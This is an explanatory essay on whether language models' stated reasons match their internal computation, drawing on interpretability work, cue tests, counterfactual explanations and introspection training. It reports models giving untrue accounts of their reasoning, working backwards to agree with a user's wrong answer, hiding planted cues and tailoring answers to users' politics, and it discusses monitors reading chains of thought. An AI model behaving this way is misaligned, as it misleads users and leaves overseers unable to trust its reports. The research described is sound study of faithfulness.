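For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues describe two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding "something near 57" lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues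 also describe a path of intermediate precision, so this account is simplified.

The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, and becomes active when the total is above zero. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for that total. Then:

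*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is above zero, so at least one term on the right must be too. The terms on the right are for 1 + 3, which is 4, and 2 + 4, which is 6, so a feature that detected every way of making 5 would also respond to a sum that isn't 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations and then grouping those with the same result.

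The interventions largely agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although treating both numbers as ending in 6 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results.

Column addition, with a carry, also gives 98 for 39 + 59, so the answer alone doesn't rule it out. Experiments inside the model give better evidence. Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The model's estimate of size therefore does not seem to rely on the path that fixes the last digit, whereas in column addition the tens digit depends on the units through the carry.

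The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the model can get the volume's year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. It's hard to explain this result as a memorised answer to the question "36 + 59".

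### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked it to explain briefly how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same groups of features as before.

| | What the model wrote | What the researchers found |
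|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | A feature for 6 plus 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5 |
| Carrying | "Carried the 1" | No carried one in the paths they describe |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate that the sum is near 92 |

The account is partly true. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, as the account describes. But the account leaves out the estimate, and it presents the steps as sequential, whereas the researchers found paths running in parallel.

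Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the one, and it learned to produce similar explanations. But it had to develop its own method of adding, which was to estimate 92 and look for a nearby number ending in 5, without explanations to imitate. This is plausible, but the graph they describe traces how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

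Lindsey and colleagues have good evidence that the two paths help to produce 95, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. They say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes. The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. The corrections that make the stand-in match the original have no interpretation, so part of the computation stays hidden, and that part could include a carry. The researchers also studied only one model, and a later one might add differently.

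### Other accounts of how models add

Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues, who used different methods and proposed that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this account, individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as a range that the total falls in or a digit that it ends with, and each neuron makes the matching answers more likely. The correct answer gets the most support.

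Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. They found that models place numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Going up corresponds to increasing size, and going round corresponds to patterns that repeat, such as the last digit. A model can then add last digits as if on a clock face with ten hours. The number 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9, and moving nine hours on from 6 leads to 5. In trigonometry, the hour for a number *n* has the coordinates cos(2π*n*/10) and sin(2π*n*/10), and the rule

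cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

gives one coordinate of the sum from those of the two numbers. A similar rule gives the other. Clocks of other sizes, including one with a hundred hours, supply more information about the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues regard their paths as high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method. The two accounts don't match completely, because some features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which doesn't fit the clock description. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model arranges numbers, while the attribution graph describes what it does with them, so both accounts could be true. But a clock calculation is a single neat procedure, unlike a bag of heuristics, and it is still unsettled how neat the model's method is.

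Baeumel and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that models solve arithmetic digit by digit. This fits the separate last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but is harder to square with an estimate of the whole sum. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, points out that when Baeumel and colleagues altered the mechanisms they had found, the carries did not change as they should have. More generally, he says nobody has found a mechanism that researchers can alter so that one digit and the carry change together and the rest of the sum stays correct. Most of the studies he reviews don't include sums with carries at all.

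These researchers agree that models handle the last digit partly on its own and combine several sources of information, but they don't agree on a complete method. Different models may use different methods. Even small networks trained only on clock arithmetic added in more than one way. None of these studies supports the claim that a model answering in one word works through the columns as a pupil would.

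### When the working is on the page

A pupil who can't do a long sum in her head can write it out and read the carried one off the paper instead of remembering it. A language model that writes a chain of thought can use its own text in a similar way. Dalton used sums of two, four and six digits to test whether a model does this.

Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. The first version had learned from example answers. The second had also learned from a judge's preferences between answers. In the final stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. Only this last version did significantly better when it wrote out its working, gaining 6.2 percentage points over answering directly. Dalton also gave each version the working written by another. All three answered more accurately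 with the final version's working, so that version had learned to write more useful working, even for models without its training.

Dalton then looked for carries inside the first and last versions. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether there was a carry into a given column. They succeeded about equally well in both versions. To find out whether the model used this information, he tried to change it by swapping parts of the model's internal activity between sums that differed in the carry at a chosen column. For example, if the model behaved as though a one had been carried into the tens column of 1234 + 2153, it should write 3397 instead of 3387, changing only the tens digit.

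One method learns which part of the activity to swap. It produced the complete predicted answer in one of 64 pairs (1.6%) for the first version and eight of 64 (12.5%) for the last. Another method replaces the activity at chosen places. It never produced the predicted answer in a separate set of 64 pairs.

A carry can be readable without being used. Imagine an adding machine with a lamp that lights up whenever the circuit carries. An engineer could read every carry from the lamp, but unscrewing the bulb wouldn't change any answers. Dalton's probes may have found something like the lamp. Alternatively, the model may use carries in a form his methods could not reach, or in places he didn't look, so the failed swaps do not rule out that it uses them.

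He had more success with the written text. He prevented the model from attending to one statement in its working and measured how much its predictions changed. The measure he used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities *P* that the model gives to possible next words with the probabilities *Q* that it gives when it can't use the statement:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

The sum runs over all the possible words. If the model normally gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, and removing the statement makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing changes, it is zero. A statement's importance is the average change in the later step it affects most, or in the final answer if that change is larger.

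Statements that applied a carry mattered more in the second and third versions than in the first. Statements that only repeated the problem mattered little in any version. A high importance score shows that the model's predictions depend on a statement, but the statement may not improve its answers. The second version's working did little to improve accuracy, even though its predictions also depended on carry statements.

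Dalton also hid a statement from the model while it wrote the rest of its working. Hiding only the statement that applied a carry caused little more disruption than hiding a random one. The previous statement often gave the same information, such as that the tens came to 12 and left one to carry. When he hid both, the final version changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he hid a random pair. For the first version, the difference was within the range of uncertainty. Hiding both also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not have caused all the disruption.

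This is evidence that the final version reached its answer by using what it had written. Claude described carrying the one only after it had answered 95, so that description can't have helped it reach the answer. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguish thinking aloud from reporting later, but a person who thinks aloud may only be describing her thoughts, while the model can also read its own words and calculate from them.

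However, working that a model writes before its answer can still be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. In its working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which led to its final answer of 4. The graph and interventions indicated that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 so that its working would reach the user's answer.

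### What the model got wrong

Claude misdescribes how it got 95, but the column working it gives still justifies the answer. The shoppers' reasons could neither explain nor justify their choice, because no pair of stockings was better than the others. Claude is more like the children who said they had added and subtracted when they had used the shortcut, since they too described a sound method that they hadn't used.

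The question "How did you get that?" may have encouraged the model to describe the usual method. The question is literally about a process, but a teacher who asks a pupil this often wants to see a method that works. A model that has learned from such exchanges will naturally reply with the method. The reply would not have been false if the model had written "The usual way to do this is to carry the one" instead of using "I", which implied that it had carried the one itself.

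An accurate account could also have justified the answer if it had included proof that the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum. Only one number with the right last digit would then be close enough. For example, with an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95. But the interventions on one sum do not show that the estimate is always that close. Column addition doesn't need this guarantee, so it is the better reason to give, even for a model that worked another way.

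The false part of the account matters to someone who wants to predict other answers, as it did with the pupil who copied her answer. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a model that combines an estimate with a remembered pair of digits might fail on a sum with twenty digits, and a user who believed its account of carrying would not expect that. A user with a long sum would do better to ask the model to write out the columns before the answer. Dalton's results suggest that some models then use the columns, and the user can check every carry whether or not the model does.

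## Do a model's stated reasons match what drives its answers?

Researchers had to examine the numbers inside Claude to find out how it added 36 and 59. Most people who rely on a language model can't do that. A doctor who asks one whether a patient is at risk of heart disease sees only the answer and the model's stated reasons. Researchers can still test those reasons without looking inside the model, by changing its input and checking whether its answers change as they would if the stated reasons were the real ones.

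Suppose the patient is a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure (the higher figure in a reading) of 135. The model answers that his risk is high and gives his blood pressure as the reason. A researcher could add a consultant's opinion to the patient's notes and, if the opinion changes the answer, check whether the model's explanation mentions it. She could ask the model what blood pressure would have made the answer "low", then test that value. Or she could show the explanation to an observer and see whether it helps the observer predict the model's answer about another patient.

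### Planting a cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the first method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted misleading cues in questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

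Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with four options.
2. Young picks a wrong option at random and asks the question again with a cue that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. If the model switches to that option, he counts the answer as influenced by the cue.
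4. For influenced answers only, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the cue.

Across 498 questions and five kinds of written cue, the models gave 10,276 answers that were influenced by a cue. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young doesn't take this as a sign of improvement, because his cues were more explicit than theirs, his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between.

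The third step has a weakness because Young asked each question only once without a cue, and a model with no strongly favored answer may change its answer by chance. If it switches at random to one of the other three options, it will land on the cued one a third of the time. Young used settings that reduce such variation, but the cue may still have had no effect on some of the answers he counted as influenced. In those cases, a chain of thought that didn't mention the cue would have left out nothing that affected the answer.

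People who read only the final answer learn even less about the cue. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the chain of thought.

Many models now work as agents that also read emails, notes and search results, so a cue can come from sources other than the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the 2026 models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material,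 such as Slack messages, from which the model must infer the user's views. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's files.

Gema and colleagues measured how often a model's chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the user's views was not enough, because a chain of thought can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without connecting the two. For all 15 models, the rate was lower when the model had to infer the user's views, and lower when the cue came from a tool. Moving the same text from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

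The answers matched the user's side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the cue arrived. Some of this agreement could be chance, since each question had only two sides. However, Gema and colleagues included only questions on which the model had stayed uncommitted without a cue. They also instructed the models to attribute information to its source. This narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting cues from the user.

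These omissions matter to developers who use one model to monitor another's chain of thought for misbehaviour. When Gema and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna a response that followed a cue and one that didn't, it rated the first as more tailored about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the answer added at most two percentage points. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

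### What counts as acknowledging it?

A chain of thought might begin "The professor thinks it is B, but let me check" and then argue for B on other grounds. A search for the word "professor" would count this as acknowledging the cue, but a judge that checks whether the professor's opinion is given as a reason would not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. When three language models also voted on the answers the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. A single stricter judge, which looked for the cue among the reasons, put it at 69.7%.

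The last two methods disagree far more about some cues than others:

| Cue | Search and vote | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give it as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
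| Somebody found it by breaking into the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, 883 answers passed the search and vote but failed with the judge, and only two did the reverse. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by search and vote, but seventh with the judge. The judge's test is closer to what "faithful" means, since a chain of thought can mention something without presenting it as a cause. But the judge saw only the text, which wasn't enough to establish whether the other reasons had played any part.

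Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the cue test because no explanation can list every influence on a decision, so one that omits a cue may still be accurate in what it includes. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers influenced by a cue came without an acknowledgement of it. They then replaced the chain of thought behind each of these answers with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had been helping to produce it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains of thought that had failed the cue test passed this second test, and in one setting 60% did.

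They also had the models write many chains of thought for the same question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. This sounds better than it is. A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, because

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads only one attempt, which would omit any mention of the professor 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was in tags or in marks beside an option.

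Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not a false statement, but some omissions matter more than others. If the consultant's opinion changed the patient's result from "low" to "high", an explanation that mentions only blood pressure leaves out the reason for the change. A chain of thought can also affect the answer without being accurate, as when Claude worked backwards from a user's answer to get a cosine.

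### Asking for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the answer to change. For example, a model that rated a patient's risk as high might state that it would have rated the risk low if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. A researcher can check this by describing the same patient to the model in a new conversation, with the blood pressure changed to 110. If the answer is still "high", the explanation was wrong.

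If the answer is now "low", the change may still be larger than necessary. Suppose the model's answer in fact turns at 120. A proposal of 130 would fail, and one of 110 would work but overshoot. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both kinds of error in seven models. They used simplified data with only two to four features, so that each model could classify every possible case. To judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000, for example, a model saw only the person's age and education, which gave 1,920 combinations. The researchers then knew exactly where its answers turned, and could work out the overshoot of any successful proposal:

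overshoot = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

Here *x* is the original case, *x*′ is the model's proposal, *x*\* is the nearest case that really gets the other answer, and *d* is the distance between two cases.

When the researchers asked the models for any change that would reverse their answer, an average of 97% of each model's proposals for the income data worked. But the proposed changes were often much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to change the description of a house so that it would value the house above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms on four floors. Almost anybody would raise their estimate for such a house, so the proposal reveals little about how o3 values houses.

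When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the success rate for income fell to 36%, because the models usually made too small a change. More capable models were no better at this overall. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every wording.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models were much better at editing a text to reverse their own answer. They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited version. One task was to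 judge whether a film review was positive, and the other was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between a model's size and how often its edits reversed its answer was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in that success rate. The trend can't continue for long, because the rate can't exceed 100% and the six or so doublings between the smallest and largest models already amount to more than 70 points.

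The studies' results probably differ in large part because they used different tasks. A model can reverse its verdict on a review by changing "terrible" to "great" if it knows what people count as praise, even if it doesn't know how it reached that verdict. Finding the blood pressure at which its answer changes is much harder, because it can't work that out from other people's views about blood pressure. The range of models matters too. Kalyvas and colleagues included very small ones, which may struggle to edit a text at all, while the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters.

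Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence before making their edits. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the models' answers no more reliably, and often less so. A person comparing the explanations would probably prefer the ones that were less accurate about the model.

### Supplying what was missing

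Models also explain a choice by naming faults in the alternatives. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by supplying the information the model had listed as missing. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates with short profiles. Asked which candidate it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the reason that the profile did not mention the director's death.

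Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile, stating that the director died in 2010. This supplied the information that was missing according to the model's explanation, and the model switched its answer to *The Hole in the Wall*. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer. It also kept that answer when he added either sentence to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned.

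The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the choice, although it was a bad reason because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*.

The overall results are less clear than this example. In a run with three models and four candidates per question, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Questions where only the missing fact changed the choice outnumbered those where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. This difference was statistically significant, but it was not significant with three other models, or with six candidates. Rastogi had designed the experiment to make another comparison, which placed the missing fact in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. That comparison was not significant in the first run either.

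Rastogi's strongest result was an effect unrelated to the content of the reasons. With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the profile the model had criticised affected the choice more than adding it to another profile. Editing the criticised profile could evidently make a difference by itself, so without the irrelevant sentences it would have been easy to give the stated reasons too much credit. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi worked alone and used fairly small models, so the study is better evidence for the method than for how models behave in general.

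### Helping an observer predict the model

If an explanation reveals what a model's answers depend on, reading it should help an observer predict the model's other answers. Researchers call this simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second profile that differs in at most two features, such as age. Five other language models see both profiles and the model's first answer, and predict its answer to the second profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual answer. They used 7,000 such pairs of profiles from seven datasets on subjects such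 as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas.

With the explanations, the observers' accuracy rose for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. A rise of ten points means more if there were few mistakes to begin with, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest rise possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30 to 20 in every 100 predictions, so the normalised gain is one third. This is a net figure, so the same fall could come from 13 corrections and three new mistakes. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which means that explanations from the best models reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third.

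Some explanations did mislead the observers. For about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, though one pair of cases isn't enough to prove it.

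The explanations helped least on such dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, and most on diabetes, where it was 42.8%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but the companies' private models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. That would also fit the strong effect that Kalyvas and colleagues found among mostly small models.

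Mayne and colleagues designed their measure partly because they expect cue tests to become useless as newer models stop following misleading cues. They may be right about obvious tricks, such as a planted answer key, but the 2026 models in Gema and colleagues' study still seemed to follow a user's political views, a cue that many people would not recognise as a trick.

### Noise, wording and the act of asking

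Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests like these can establish whether an explanation is faithful, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If the doctor's model changes its answer when the blood pressure falls to 110, it might have done so at 135 too. This is a fair criticism of any test that relies on one run, but researchers can measure the variation. Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times and calculated the gain an observer would achieve by knowing the most likely answer every time. For Qwen3-32B, that gain was 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore can't account for most of the explanations' shortfall.

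Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation may alter the decision. In the housing experiment, models sometimes chose differently when they had to give a rationale first. A researcher may then be testing an explanation of an answer that the model wouldn't otherwise have given. She can avoid this by asking for the explanation only after the answer, as the counterfactual studies did. That isn't possible with a chain of thought, because the text is part of how the model reaches its answer. Answers given after a rationale also matter to users who always ask for reasons first, as a doctor might.

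Their point about wording is harder to dismiss. A missing comma can change a model's answer, so an edit may reverse the answer for reasons unrelated to what the edit means. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences show that this happens and how to control for it.

Szeider used this sensitivity to wording to test what models report about their own state. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a program rejected whatever data they submitted and gave a new reason each time. At each step, the model had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It also had a tool that supposedly cleared internal strain and restored a neutral state, but only returned a message.

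After a model used the tool with the soothing description, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models. The description mattered more than the message the tool returned, since ratings fell just as much when Szeider kept the description and made the message neutral. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task, so the lower ratings did not reflect progress.

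The ratings may still have been true. A patient who takes a sugar pill may truthfully report that he feels better, and Szeider leaves open whether the tool's description changed only the models' reports or also some internal state that the reports reflected. In either case, such a rating is not a reliable way to find out how the task is going.

### Predicting an answer without knowing its cause

The cue test results are worse than the prediction test results, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose the doctor's model explains that the patient's age and blood pressure put him at high risk. This could help a colleague predict its answers about many other patients. But if a consultant's opinion in the notes changed the answer this time, the explanation fails the cue test because it omits that opinion. It will still do well in the prediction test as long as the other patients' notes contain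 no such opinions. In cue tests, researchers look for a particular omission in cases they designed to produce it, whereas Mayne and colleagues used ordinary records. Asking a model for the smallest change that would alter its answer tests something different, because the model may correctly report that blood pressure matters but be unable to give the figure at which its answer changes.

Successful prediction is weaker evidence for an explanation than a match with the mechanism, because a false explanation can predict well. Someone who believed Claude when it said it had carried the one would expect it to answer 85 to 47 + 38, and would be right whenever it added correctly. The mistake could show only on sums where column addition and Claude's real method give different answers. The two cases in each of Mayne and colleagues' pairs were very similar, which leaves less chance of finding such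 a difference.

In another experiment, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the stronger models in each family, their own explanations gave average gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and the substitutes gave 28.0% to 33.2%. So a model with no access to how the first had reached its answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. That benefit could have come from general knowledge about heart disease or incomes that the models share.

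The remaining advantage, of 1.7 to 4.3 points, was consistent across all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access. It shows that a model's own explanation carries some information that the substitute lacks. But the model may not have observed how it reached its answer. A tendency to give weight to age, for example, could shape both its verdicts on patients and the reasons it writes afterwards.

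The doctor may only need an explanation that helps her predict which patients the model is likely to call high risk, even if it doesn't match the model's mechanism. A complete record of the model's internal activity would match the mechanism perfectly and be no use to her. But she can rely on the explanation only for patients like the ones in the test. If the next patient's notes include a consultant's opinion, the model may not mention it, even if its explanations predicted well for patients whose notes had none.

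## Can a model learn to report its own computation?

A model that leaves the consultant's opinion out of its explanation to the doctor has usually not been trained to mention such things. Its developers rewarded it for predicting text and for giving answers that people liked, and neither reward depends on whether its statements about itself are true. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to train models to describe themselves accurately. They find out what a model does by running it or looking inside it, then train it on correct reports.

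### What ordinary training rewards

Suppose the training text contains the words "I added the ones, got 15 and carried the 1". When the model reaches "carried the", it must predict the next word. If it gives "1" a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training reduces this penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on how the model itself adds, so a model that carries and one that doesn't will both learn to write "1".

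Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. These descriptions give a model a "playbook" for acting as if it can introspect, whether or not it can. Later training on people's preferences doesn't solve the problem, because someone who sees only the model's text will probably prefer a tidy account of carrying digits to a strange one about an estimate of 92.

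Ordinary training produces some true self-reports. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. It didn't need to examine its own design to learn this. He therefore also requires a report to be grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.

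### Learning from interpretability tools

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model can learn to accurately report its internal workings. The researchers train one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target, which stays fixed. In the main comparison, the explainer is either a copy of the target or a different model. Training changes the copy but not the target, so even the copy isn't strictly explaining itself.

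The explainers learned three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** At each word, the activity in one layer of the target is a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. A feature is another such list, *v*, and its activity is *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … , which is large when the two lists match well. The researchers insert *v* into a question in place of a word, and the explainer has to say what the feature responds to, such as city names. The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue in which language models have labelled features by looking at text that activates them.
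- **Predicting the effect of a change inside the target.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change, and to what. Running the altered target gives the correct answer.
- **Predicting the effect of removing a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without it. The researchers find out by removing the hint and running the target again.

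The third task uses the cue test for training. The table gives the main results for two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For features, the score is the average similarity to the catalogue's label, rated by another language model and scaled to 100. For the other tasks, it is the percentage of predictions that were entirely right.

| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target without this training |
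|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict an internal change | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict an internal change | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Predict the effect of a hint | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Predict the effect of a hint | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half of the cases, but before training it predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. The copy also beat the other model in every row, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access.

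It also learned from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

### What gives the copy its advantage?

The copy's advantage on features seems to come from having internal activity similar to the target's. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 77.0, which is no worse than the copy. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. Its internal lists are longer than the target's, so the researchers had to train a conversion between the two formats. When they first trained this conversion to make the two models' activity match, the score rose to 74.1. When the target was another model, Gemma-2-9B, a copy of it scored 43.5, while a version further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1. An explainer therefore needs to be able to read the target's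 activity and put it into words, but it doesn't have to be the same model.

On the hint task, the explainer receives no internal activity. Qwen could predict its own answer without the hint by working out the question, whereas Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen tends to make. Qwen may have a similar advantage when predicting an internal change. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen without showing it the inserted activity, and it scored 59.9, compared with 64.0 for the copy that saw it. Llama scored 54.1 even though it saw the activity. More than half of Qwen's lead over Llama therefore doesn't depend on reading that activity.

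These results show privileged access in one sense, because a different model with the same training examples couldn't match the copy. But they don't show that the copy observes its own computation. It may do better because it represents things the same way as the target and tends to give the same answers.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had already found that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any working.

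The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On types of question that were not in this training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. In the reverse comparison, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so neither model was better at predicting both. More training examples would not have closed the gap in the first comparison, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

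In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without asking it any more questions about itself. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

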